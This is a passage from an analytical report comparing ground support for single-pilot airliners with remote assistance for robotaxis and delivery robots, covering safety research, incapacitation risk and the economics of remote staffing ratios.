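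Robotaxi companies can also copy how metro standards deal with the missing driver. The IEC starts from the jobs that drivers and other staff do on a conventional train and identifies the hazards that arise without those staff. The British principles add things a driver does without being asked, such as noticing damaged track or severe weather. Yokohama's designers missed one of these jobs, noticing that the train was going the wrong way. A company that removes its safety drivers should make the same kind of list and decide whether the car, a remote person or nobody will now do each job. Where it chooses a remote person, it should check that the person would find out in time to act.

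## Can support from the ground replace a second airline pilot?

European and American rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two ways of flying with fewer at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one rests during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft carries only one pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists help from the ground among the measures that might make up for the missing pilot in both cases.

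### What the second pilot does

On a normal flight, one pilot flies while the other monitors, talks to air traffic control, runs checklists, and manages aircraft systems. Each checks the other's decisions and settings. If one falls ill, the other takes over.

Airlines have cut cockpit crews before. In the 1950s a crew usually had five people: a captain, a first officer, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment let the two pilots take over the other three jobs. Supporters of single-pilot flying see it as the next step, though it would be the first cut to leave only one person on board who could fly the aircraft.

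Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* summarises a NASA experiment in which pilots flew complete simulated flights both together and alone. Alone, they had a higher workload and made more errors, but these were minor (missed radio call signs) and the work was manageable. The pilots felt they could not have coped alone in bad weather, at a complicated or unfamiliar airport, or with any abnormal event. The second pilot therefore seems to matter most on the few flights where something goes wrong, which is when proposals for ground support would have someone on the ground step in.

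### NASA's ground operators

An airline dispatcher already plans each flight, monitors it and shares responsibility for its safety with the captain. According to Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, each dispatcher serves around 20 aircraft. They describe three ways to extend the job:

- A hybrid operator is qualified as both a dispatcher and a pilot. When one flight needs sustained help, the operator stays with it and passes the others to colleagues.
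- A specialist is a pilot on standby. Dispatchers look after the flights and hand over any that gets into trouble.
- A harbour pilot knows the airspace around a busy airport and joins each flight for its departure or arrival.

In all three, the captain stays in command unless incapacitated. The ground operator can change the route and the autopilot's settings, a level of control between remote assistance and remote driving.

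*Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2015) tested whether ground operators need to be familiar with a flight beforehand to help it in an emergency. If they do, each operator can serve fewer flights. Thirty-five commercial pilots worked at a simulated ground station, and people working with the researchers played the captains and air traffic controllers. Each pilot did six scenarios of 15 to 30 minutes over the Rocky Mountains, where bad weather can close several airports at once.

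In four of the six scenarios, the pilot looked after ten aircraft and answered routine calls, then received a request from one of them for dedicated help with a more serious problem, such as a failed hydraulic pump or a critically ill passenger. In two of these four, the pilot had already taken a call from that aircraft about a minor matter. In the remaining two scenarios, the pilot joined a flight they had never seen. All six scenarios ended in a diversion to another airport.

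Knowing the flight beforehand made no detectable difference to how accurately pilots answered questions about it, how effective they felt or how safe they thought it was. Pilots new to the flight answered in about 5.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for those who had watched it but not spoken to its captain. Afterwards, the pilots rated the specialist arrangement slightly safer than the hybrid one. Some had found it hard to stop thinking about their other nine aircraft.

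This is good evidence that a pilot with suitable displays can join an unfamiliar flight and quickly be useful, but weaker evidence that this pilot can replace a first officer. The captain was well in every scenario, and none included an aborted take-off or landing. Brandt and colleagues mostly report ratings and answers to questions, not how well the pilots flew. They also did not compare ground operators with a second pilot in the cockpit.

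An earlier NASA experiment, which Johnson also summarises, did compare how pairs of pilots handled difficult diversions side by side and in separate rooms with an open voice link. They flew about equally well, but the separated pairs were confused about each other's actions much more often. NASA then added video, shared charts and a panel showing who was responsible for each task. With a first officer at a ground station, crews completed all their flights successfully, though the pilots still preferred to sit together.

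### When a flight in trouble needs its own pilot

Matessa and colleagues estimate that single-pilot flying would save about half of cockpit crew costs, before the airline pays for ground staff and automation. Supporters also expect a pilot shortage, and *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, gives both economics and the projected shortage as reasons for smaller crews.

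An airline's savings depend on how many flights each ground operator can serve. The table shows the staff on duty for 100 flights in progress.

| Arrangement | In the cockpit | On the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots on each flight | 200 | 5 | 205 |
| One pilot, plus a ground first officer for each flight | 100 | 105 | 205 |
| One pilot, plus a hybrid operator for every ten flights | 100 | 10 | 110 |
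| The same, with enough operators for 20 flights in trouble at once | 100 | 28 | 128 |
| One pilot, plus harbour pilots for every take-off and landing on short flights | 100 | 65 | 165 |

A ground first officer for each flight saves no staff, as Matessa and colleagues point out, and the airline also has to buy ground stations and data links. If trouble is rare, hybrid operators cut total staff almost in half. But bad weather can put many flights in trouble together, much as the San Francisco blackout did with Waymo's cars. If five of the 100 flights need dedicated help and only ten operators are on duty, the other five operators must share 95 flights, or 19 each. If ten flights need dedicated help, nobody is left for the other 90. In the experiment by Brandt and colleagues, virtual dispatchers took the other nine aircraft, so the experiment did not measure how real colleagues would cope with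 them.

An airline could keep 18 more pilots on standby, as in the fourth row, and still employ far fewer people than now. Covering take-offs and landings could reduce the savings more. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that their operators might have joined too slowly to help with an aborted landing, and suggest scheduling dedicated help for every departure and arrival. If that takes 90 minutes per flight, including a half-hour briefing before departure, the airline would still need 60% of the second pilot's time on a two-hour flight, counting the briefing, but only 14% on a ten-hour flight. Regional airlines, for which crews are an especially large cost, would therefore save the least.

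Letting one pilot rest during the cruise differs from relying on ground support because the backup is on board. Matessa and colleagues expect long flights that now carry two full crews to need three pilots instead of four, cutting pilot costs by 25%. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect no such benefit in Europe unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' duty hours, and they found no sign that this was planned.

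NASA has also worked with Wisk, a developer of autonomous aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft on routes around the San Francisco Bay Area. At that ratio, 100 flights would need 34 supervisors and no pilots on board.

### The European study

EASA commissioned a research group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. Rutten and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments, one for the Airbus A320 and one for the A350. They then went through the events a crew might face, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, and considered what would change if one pilot were away resting. In their experiments, the resting pilot was to be away for 150 minutes,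 including time to wake up and be briefed.

They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. Their main concerns were:

- **Incapacitation:** In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might be too late, and cargo flights may not have any.
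- **Fatigue:** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Waking up:** Grogginess can impair a pilot for up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the experiments found it unrealistic to stay out of decisions for a fixed period during an emergency.
- **Cross-checking:** One lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a medical diversion. The crew corrected this only after the other pilot came back.
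- **Toilet breaks:** The lone pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure is especially hard to handle. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen may have only 15 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot's rest had just been interrupted, although that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Airlines can already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies alone. But a pilot napping in the next seat is easier to reach than one in a rest area, and the proposed period of flying alone is much longer.

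Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. The study therefore doesn't show that flying with one pilot during cruise would be less safe in a purpose-built cockpit. It also provides little evidence about ground support, because its plan for serious trouble was to wake the second pilot.

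### Are the unions right about incapacitation?

Pilot unions oppose both proposals. ALPA, a North American pilots' union, argues that the risks of single-pilot flying far outweigh its benefits, and one of its objections concerns the security of the data link. According to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, cabin crew, air traffic controllers and engineers have also joined the campaign.

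Complete incapacitation is rare. Matessa and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study that found 39 cases on US airline flights from 1993 to 1998, or one per 2.2 million flight hours. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a rate ten times lower from the same study, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

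But incapacitation can be deadly when nobody else on board can fly. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. In on-demand commercial flying, such as charters, 32 cases of incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed the aircraft safely in all 51 cases. This strongly supports the unions' claim that a second pilot saves lives, but it compares a second pilot with no backup at all, because none of the on-demand flights had a ground operator who could land the aircraft.

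With one pilot on board instead of two, complete incapacitation might happen about half as often, or once per 4.4 million hours. Regulators usually want catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. If they applied that standard here, a rough calculation suggests that ground support and automation together could fail in only about one incapacitation in 230. Plant operators are usually assumed to fail far more often, on one alarm in ten.

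Proving such reliability would take about 690 realistic trials in a row without a failure. The 35 pilots in the experiment by Brandt and colleagues did 210 scenarios between them, none with an incapacitated captain.

Partial incapacitation is much more common and harder to assess. In the European survey, 4,161 pilots gave information on incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, thousands of times the FAA's rate for complete incapacitation. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Serious airline accidents are so rare that most of these episodes must have been harmless, but nobody knows how many were harmless only because a colleague was there to notice.

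The unions also raise a reasonable concern about the data link. Matessa and colleagues, who favour the idea, acknowledge that the text-message system many airliners use had no encryption or authentication, so an attacker could trick pilots into accepting a fake clearance. For single-pilot passenger flights, they envisaged a link that would fail a thousand times less often than the one then in use and cut the delay from 40 seconds to 0.3. They expected technology to allow this within about 20 years if someone funded it.

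Even that link could fail while the captain was incapacitated. In that case, NASA plans for the aircraft to choose an airport and land there by itself. An aircraft that can do this reliably can survive the captain's incapacitation without a ground operator. By the removal test, the operator would then add little protection in that emergency, although they could still help if the software handled a decision badly.

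### What regulators have decided

In June 2025 EASA said that airlines would need new cockpit technology and more research before it could consider either proposal. It plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, and to prove it first on flights with two pilots. In *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, Goytia (2025) reports that the agency had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027.

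The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, considers the idea stalled for now, according to FLYER. But ALPA's *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended. Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* reports that manufacturers' projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which develops advanced cockpit automation, may stay at the research stage for years.

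*FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets with one pilot, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the previous rules. These jets are not airliners and had no dedicated ground operators. But the decision is a warning for any plan that depends on lone pilots following special procedures, such as leaving a colleague out of decisions for half an hour after they wake.

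### An aircraft cannot stop

A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote staff can usually stop, but an airliner has to keep flying, perhaps for hours over an ocean, and then land. If its only pilot is incapacitated, the backup has to keep working until the aircraft has landed.

During cruise, however, a ground operator often has more time than a robotaxi's remote assistant. Taking a minute to understand the problem would be far too slow for a car approaching a child, but acceptable for many faults at 35,000 feet with the autopilot working. Near the ground, an airliner may also need a response within seconds.

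The burden of proof also differs between aviation and robotaxis. In aviation, the second pilot stays until someone shows that flying without one is equally safe, so missing evidence counts against the change. Because manufacturers withheld details of their systems, Rutten and colleagues could not credit those systems with replacing a pilot. American robotaxi companies could withhold their rates of remote help from Senator Markey and keep operating, partly because federal law does not require them to prove equal safety before they remove the driver.

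The aviation test is also harder to pass because airliners with two pilots are already extremely safe. Robotaxi companies usually compare their cars with ordinary human drivers, and can show a large improvement even if a human supervisor on board would make the cars safer.

Requiring proof before the second pilot is removed can make that proof hard to collect. EASA's plan partly solves this, because a smart cockpit can monitor thousands of flights while the second pilot is still there to correct its mistakes, much as robotaxi companies test with safety drivers. These flights should produce good data on fatigue and everyday errors, but very little on complete incapacitation, which happens about once in two million flight hours. Regulators would still have to rely mainly on simulators to judge whether someone on the ground could land the aircraft safely.

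## What does a company gain by cutting remote staff?

Robotaxi companies have already removed their only driver, whereas airlines still hope to save money by flying with one pilot instead of two. Cutting remote staff as well would probably save a large company such as Waymo less than a dollar a ride, though a small fleet has much more to gain per ride.

### Most of the saving comes early

A simple model gives the cost of remote staff:

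cost per vehicle-hour = hourly cost of one remote worker ÷ vehicles per remote worker

The table assumes that each worker costs $30 an hour. The ratio of 43 is Waymo's from February 2026, which counts idle cars.

| Vehicles per remote worker | Cost per vehicle-hour | Saved compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | |
| 3 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| 43 | $0.70 | $2.30 |
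| 100 | $0.30 | $0.40 |

Going from one vehicle per person to three saves 50 times as much as going from 43 to 100.

A more detailed model shows the same pattern. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), from a directorate of the French transport ministry, compares ten driverless cars with the same service run by human drivers, including the cost of sensors, software, maintenance and field staff. If one field worker covers all ten cars, the driverless service costs 63% more than the conventional one when each car has its own remote operator, 11% less when each operator covers three cars, 26% less with five, and 37% less with ten. If a larger fleet followed the same curve, going from ten cars per operator to 43 would save roughly another eight percentage points, and going from 43 to 100 about one and a half.

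Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston reached a similar conclusion in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (2024), using observations of working services and 27 expert interviews. Costs were highly sensitive to staffing when each worker covered few vehicles, but companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly. Utilisation and annual mileage affected costs most.

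Waymo's mileage per car is already high. Its February figures work out to about 69,000 miles a year, close to the 70,000 that *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) assumes for a New York taxi.

### About 88 cents a ride

Waymo has roughly 70 remote agents on duty at all times, so it pays for about 11,760 hours of remote work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is 1.8 minutes per ride. At $30 an hour, the work costs about $0.88 per ride, or about $18 million a year.

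A human driver would cost far more. A Waymo car drives about ten miles per ride, including empty miles, which takes 40 minutes at an average of 15 mph. At the same $30 an hour, a driver would add $20 to the cost of each ride.

If Waymo cut its agents from 70 to 30, which is one for every 100 cars, it would save about $10.5 million a year, or 50 cents a ride. That is a significant sum, but Waymo probably charges many times 50 cents per ride, so the saving would not change its finances dramatically.

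### Wages and offshoring

The companies didn't disclose what remote staff earn in their letters to Senator Markey. The closest substitute is the French model's planning assumption that a remote operator costs 1.25 times as much as a driver because the job requires extra training. If a driver costs €40,000 a year including employer charges, an operator costs €50,000, or about €31 an hour over a 1,600-hour year. DGITM adds €15,000 a year for each operator's workstation and premises.

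Other costs could raise the figure. Aurora offers its remote specialists bonuses, shares and benefits. At May Mobility, agents actively work 6 hours 55 minutes of a shift lasting 7 hours 45 minutes, so a wage of $30 becomes about $34 per active hour if the company pays for breaks. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact wage. Waymo's remote assistance would cost $1.47 a ride at $50 an hour and 44 cents at $15.

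Offshoring lowers the cost of remote staff without reducing their number. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, through vendors that the company supervises. If an agent there costs $8 an hour, an invented figure, Waymo's average cost falls to $19 an hour, or 56 cents a ride. To save as much by cutting jobs in an all-American team, Waymo would have to remove 26 of the 70 agents, leaving 44 to handle the queue when a power cut fills it.

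Cheaper labour also weakens the case for cutting staff. Keeping one position filled around the clock for a year costs about $262,000 at $30 an hour but $70,000 at $8. A company could use part of the difference to pay for spare agents. Staff in Manila can cover the American night during their own daytime, which should reduce fatigue.

Senator Markey's office considers overseas staff a serious risk to safety, security and privacy. The extra delay matters little when staff only give advice, but dependence on international links is a greater concern. Waymo can move work to another centre if one fails, but losing contact with both Philippine sites at once would leave it with only half its usual agents, unless it could call in more.

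Offshoring is also harder for companies that allow remote driving, because California's SB 1246 will keep remote drivers in the United States.

### Which companies feel the most pressure?

New services have the strongest reason to raise their fleet ratio, because a control room needs a minimum number of people however few cars it serves. DGITM assumes at least two, so that one can look after the rest of the fleet while the other is busy. With ten cars, two people cost $6 per car-hour, more than eight times Waymo's cost. If the company adds ten cars and the same two people can handle all twenty, it halves this cost without cutting staff.

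Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, had a much more expensive arrangement. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found 1.5 workers per Cruise car. If that figure counts employees working 40 hours a week, not people on duty at once, about one person was on duty for every three cars. That would cost more than $10 per car-hour.

Companies that sell cheap services also face strong pressure to cut remote staff, because they have less revenue to cover each minute of help. Suppose a delivery robot makes two deliveries an hour. Employing one remote worker for every three robots adds $5 to the cost of each delivery, which could use up the whole fee. With one worker for every 43 robots, the added cost is 35 cents.

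A delivery company cannot simply choose the higher ratio, however. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores navigation software by its economic cost, bases its charge for remote assistance on an operator's estimate that its robots navigate over 80% of their environment themselves. If a person has to help for the remaining fifth of the time, one person can serve at most five robots, even with perfect scheduling, and the help adds $3 to each delivery. A company with robots like these needs better software before it can cut many staff.

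Low fares put Chinese robotaxis in a similar position. On its record day in Shenzhen, Pony.ai's newest model earned RMB 394 per car from 25 orders, or about RMB 16 an order, according to *Pony.ai Reports 160% Year-Over-Year Revenue Growth in Robotaxi Services for Q4 2025* (2026). Suppose remote staff cost RMB 30 an hour and the cars run 16 hours a day. One person for every three cars would use up 41% of that revenue, and one for every 20 would use up 6%. Both shares would be higher on an ordinary day, when each car earns less. Wang Haojun of Pony.ai, quoted by Longport, names the remote assistance ratio and the size of the operation as the two keys to operating at scale.

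For a mature robotaxi service, the saving per ride is small, but the total grows with the fleet. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of around 35,000 American robotaxis in 2030. At one remote worker per 43 cars, they would need 814 people on duty, costing $213 million a year. At one per 100, the cost would be $92 million. The companies would save over $120 million a year between them, or about 50 cents per ride.

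A growing company can get this saving without layoffs by adding cars faster than agents. Waymo expects its requests per mile to keep falling and says its staffing levels "will change accordingly". The risk is that a company raises the number of cars per agent faster than requests per mile fall, or uses up the spare capacity it needs for surges.

### The rest of the workforce

Remote assistants are only a small part of the labour behind a robotaxi. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the driver can account for more than half of a conventional taxi's cost. Robotaxis avoid that cost but need control centres, more expensive hardware and more maintenance, and their rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China.

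Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, studied what happens to the rest of a taxi driver's job when software takes over the driving. Using government occupation data, direct observation, interviews and archives, they found that companies split some tasks among several roles, combine others into a new or larger job, and create roles that support the automation, a pattern they call scaffolding.

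A taxi driver who notices a wet seat wipes it. In a Waymo car, a remote agent may check by camera whether the car is clean, and someone at a depot cleans it. If the company removes the agent, software or someone at the depot has to do the check, so the company may spend some of the money it saves in the control room elsewhere. The study does not estimate how many people the industry will need.

The 2024 cost model by Kaplan and colleagues estimates that frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76% if robotaxis replaced traditional taxis, while the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. A traditional taxi firm with as many cars on the road as Waymo had in February, an estimated 1,200 to 2,400, would need roughly 5,000 to 10,000 drivers working 40 hours a week. If the model's range applied to Waymo, the company would have 1,200 to 4,300 frontline workers. Keeping 70 remote agents on duty takes about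 300 employees, so remote agents would make up at most a quarter of that workforce. A company seeking large savings would probably find more in cleaning, charging and repairs.

### What thin staffing costs the company

If the average fare is $20, a staffing cut that saves 50 cents a ride pays off only if it loses the company fewer than one fare in 40. Hubbard's California figures show Waymo's cars making about four stops with remote help per 100 rides. If having fewer staff slowed the answers and every such stop led to a refund, the company would lose 80 cents a ride, more than it saved. If only one in ten led to a refund, it would lose eight cents a ride and still come out ahead.

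Unanswered requests can also lead to expensive field visits. In the French model, a remote intervention takes three minutes and a field visit takes 30, and field staff cost more per hour, so each visit costs 12 times as much as remote help. If remote workers cost $30 an hour, a remote intervention costs $1.50 and a field visit costs $18.

Spare staff are especially expensive for small fleets. DGITM also modelled ten driverless shuttles, each requesting help once an hour, with field staff shared with other services. If the service can be down up to 10% of the time because all staff are busy, it needs two remote operators and costs 18% less than a service with drivers. If it can be down only 0.01% of the time, it needs four, which eliminates the saving and makes it cost 1% more. If better software reduces requests to one per shuttle every ten hours, two remote operators are enough even for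 the 0.01% target.

Staffing for rare emergencies is harder to justify in a budget. During the San Francisco blackout, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area. At the company's February average of 19 rides per car a day and $20 a fare, a full day without them would cost about $316,000 in fares. Cutting from 70 agents to 30 would save as much money as the company would lose in 33 such days. A finance department that counted only lost fares would make the cut unless it expected a blackout every couple of weeks.

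A regulator's response can change that calculation. On the same assumptions, a nationwide suspension would cost Waymo about $1.1 million a day in fares, so nine or ten days would wipe out the annual saving. In Wuhan, passengers could not book Apollo Go's cars for about four months. Waymo also lost business and engineering time to its freeway suspension and recalls in November 2026. Nobody has shown that thin staffing caused any of these events, and more agents might not have prevented them, but they show how expensive a visible failure can be.

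### Who pays for a stalled car?

A company compares the cost of staff with the harm it would suffer itself. Other people often suffer much of the harm when help is slow, so a company can have too few spare staff even if its managers calculate correctly. It gains from hiring only if:

company's share of the harm × total harm prevented > cost of the extra staff

Suppose ten spare agents cost $2.6 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm. If the company would bear 30% of that harm, the agents save it only $1.5 million, so it doesn't hire them. Society as a whole is then $2.4 million worse off than if it had hired them. The company would need to bear at least 52% of the harm to recover the cost of the agents.

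The other people affected during the blackout included passengers, drivers stuck behind stopped cars, a patient whose ambulance arrived late, and fire crews and a 911 dispatcher stuck on hold. The city paid for the crews' and dispatcher's time. When a police officer or firefighter moves a robotaxi, the company also avoids sending its own field worker.

However, the public and regulators can penalize a company out of proportion to the harm it caused. California barred Waymo from its freeways even though the closed-lane incidents on Route 101 had injured nobody. Guillaud recounts that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had regarded his city as a laboratory for autonomous technology, but urged Congress to regulate it after the blackout and the traffic jam on 4 July. A company that expects such reactions has a strong reason to keep spare staff.

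But these reactions follow dramatic failures. They do little about the many small delays that thin staffing could cause, such as a bus stuck for two minutes behind a car waiting for remote help. They can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. After the Wuhan stoppage, China paused new permits for Baidu's competitors as well as for Baidu. Because one company's failure can also hurt its competitors, each company has less reason to spend on prevention than would be best for the industry as a whole.

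California's fines would be too small to offset the savings from cutting remote staff. SB 1246 caps the fine for a car that obstructs an emergency at $10,000. Even if all three Waymo cars known to have hindered emergency services in the blackout had qualified, the fines would have totaled at most $30,000. Ten spare agents cost nearly 90 times that each year. The law's requirement that staff be able to respond immediately could be a much stronger incentive, because permit renewal depends on it.

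## How far have companies got in removing remote humans?

Companies have taken people out of vehicles much faster than out of control rooms. Several robotaxi and delivery companies now run robots with nobody on board or walking alongside, and some have raised the number of robots per remote worker. None appears to have set a date for running without any remote workers.

### Robotaxis

Cruise gave an unusually full account of its remote help in November 2023, shortly after California suspended its driverless permits. The New York Times had reported that staff assisted its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that cars opened a remote session that often, but that many resolved the problem before anyone looked. He said cars received remote assistance for 2% to 4% of their driverless time. The company told CNBC that it had about one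 remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, but did not specify whether that included idle cars.

These figures are consistent with each other. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time would keep one assistant busy for 30% of a shift, and 20 cars that each need it 4% of the time would take up 80%. Vogt also thought the rate was already so low that reducing it further would save little. A company that believes this has little financial reason to eliminate remote help, even if its software could make that possible.

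Waymo says its requests for remote help per mile have fallen, but it has published no numbers. In California, its rate of stops with remote help was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026. The reported fall could still be real, because Waymo's claim covers a longer period and includes brief requests that the state's data probably leave out. But if the rate of longer stops per mile stays constant, the number of those stops and the work they create will grow as fast as the fleet's mileage.

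Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one remote assistant covered about 20 cars, and that it aimed to reach 30 by the end of that year. Chinese trial guidance from 2023 called for one remote safety officer for every three cars, so either Pony.ai's assistants don't count as safety officers or local authorities allowed more cars per person. Pony.ai can raise the number of cars per assistant by scheduling fewer assistants, so the figure would be better evidence of progress alongside the number of requests per car.

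Tesla has made the most visible change of 2026 by removing the monitors who rode in its robotaxis. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed a million "unsupervised" miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That increase amounts to roughly 100,000 miles a week, about a fortieth of what Waymo drove in February.

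"Unsupervised" here means that no monitor is in the car, but Tesla still has remote operators as backup. The new Cybercab may depend on them more. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that this two-seater, which has no steering wheel or pedals, is already part of the robotaxi service in some American cities. If a Cybercab gets stuck, a police officer can't climb in and drive it away, as one did with the Waymo car in Austin.

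Outsiders have measured Tesla's remote help only through crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4 automation. The interventions do show that the operators are used in practice. But crash reports leave out every trip on which an operator helped and there was no crash, so we can't work out from them how often the cars need help.

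Tesla's forecasts have been too optimistic. In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Tesla's first public robotaxi service began in June 2025, with a human monitor in each car.

Avride, a smaller company whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas, plans to remove its safety drivers and begin fully driverless operations in 2027. Koetsier (2026), in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of*, reports that it has more than 200 vehicles. Its chief commercial officer, Sergei Kirillov, says the economics don't work until the safety drivers are gone. A driverless Avride service would probably need remote staff, as its competitors do.

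Aurora told Senator Markey that it had retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistance specialists. It is also working with a training group in Dallas to prepare future recruits for jobs in the field. Moving people from trucks to a control room still greatly reduces labour if each specialist covers several trucks, but Aurora hasn't published that number.

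### The Seoul robots that drive 99.2% of the way alone

The best record of change over time comes from a small grocery delivery service in Seoul's Gangnam district. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery app Baemin, makes the deliveries with its own pavement robots, called Dilly. In December 2026 it announced that the robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention.

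According to the company's other figures, reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), the service began in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20. The distance they drive by themselves has grown from 56 km a month to over 7,000 km, and remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. At launch, one controller had to watch two or three robots continuously. According to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), a controller could handle more than ten by April 2026 and now handles more than 20.

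The 99.2% figure is a share of distance, but the headline of Lee's article presents it as a share of journeys, which is a much stronger claim. The remaining 0.8% of the distance comes to about 56 km a month. The number of interventions depends on how far a robot travels during each one, which Woowa hasn't disclosed. The table assumes a robot travels 3 km per order.

| Distance covered during each intervention | Interventions a month | Interventions per order |
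|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | About 11,300 | 4.8 |
| 20 metres | About 2,800 | 1.2 |
| 100 metres | About 560 | 0.24 |

All three rows are consistent with 99.2%. In the top row, a person helps nearly five times per delivery on average, and in the bottom row about once every four deliveries. The true number of times a person helps could be higher, because answering a question while the robot stands still adds nothing to the distance.

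The same service relies more on remote help when measured by time instead of distance. At 5 km/h, a 3 km trip takes 36 minutes. If the robot needs help 1.2 times per trip, and each time waits 30 seconds and then moves under remote control for 15 seconds, it spends about 2.5% of the trip being helped. That is within the range Vogt gave for Cruise, even though the robot still drives 99.2% of the distance on its own.

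Woowa's announcement, as Lee and 변 describe it, doesn't break down interventions by cause, so the 0.8% isn't necessarily made up of the hardest moments, such as crossing a road. Rojas (2026) claims in the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that remote staff steer the robot through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel, but neither Lee nor 변 reports this. People may well help at some crossings, but the figures don't show how many.

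The rise from two or three robots per controller to more than 20 also needs careful interpretation, because the fleet has only about 20 robots and the ratio must include those waiting for an order. If the robots run 14 hours every day, the fleet travels about 17 km in an average hour. At 5 km/h, only three or four robots are moving at a typical moment. One person can probably look after that many easily, but the ratio isn't evidence that one person could look after 20 moving robots.

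Total demand for help has probably risen too, even though each delivery needs much less of it. The monthly distance is 125 times what it was at launch, and the average distance per order has grown by 17%, so the service now makes roughly 107 times as many deliveries. With an eighth as many interventions per delivery, controllers would intervene about 13 times as often as in the first month. This is only an estimate, and the service was tiny in that first month.

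Woowa credits the gains partly to giving controllers a task only when a robot needs intervention, instead of having them watch every robot all the time. As with most robotaxis, this means nobody is watching when a robot fails to detect its own mistake. The change is easier to justify for a slow pavement robot than for a car, because a collision at walking pace usually does less damage and the robot can often stop almost at once.

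Japan's Robot Delivery Association has been studying how to make a similar change, from one person continuously watching four robots to one person looking after many without continuous watching. It is examining whether constant watching is necessary, and whether the other robots can keep going while the operator helps one of them. The answer to the second question largely determines how many robots one person can look after, because if every robot had to stop whenever the operator was busy, adding robots would soon add more waiting than deliveries.

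Woowa's robotics head, Kim Byung-oh, said in an August interview that reducing the last 1% was a continuing fight 전 (2026), in *[인터뷰] "2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. The company was still improving how the robots drive in bad weather, and had added a rear camera because the old model couldn't see directly behind itself. It also wants the robots to enter apartment buildings and use lifts. Interventions could rise again for a while as a result, since lifts, shared doors and corridors pose problems that don't arise on the pavement.

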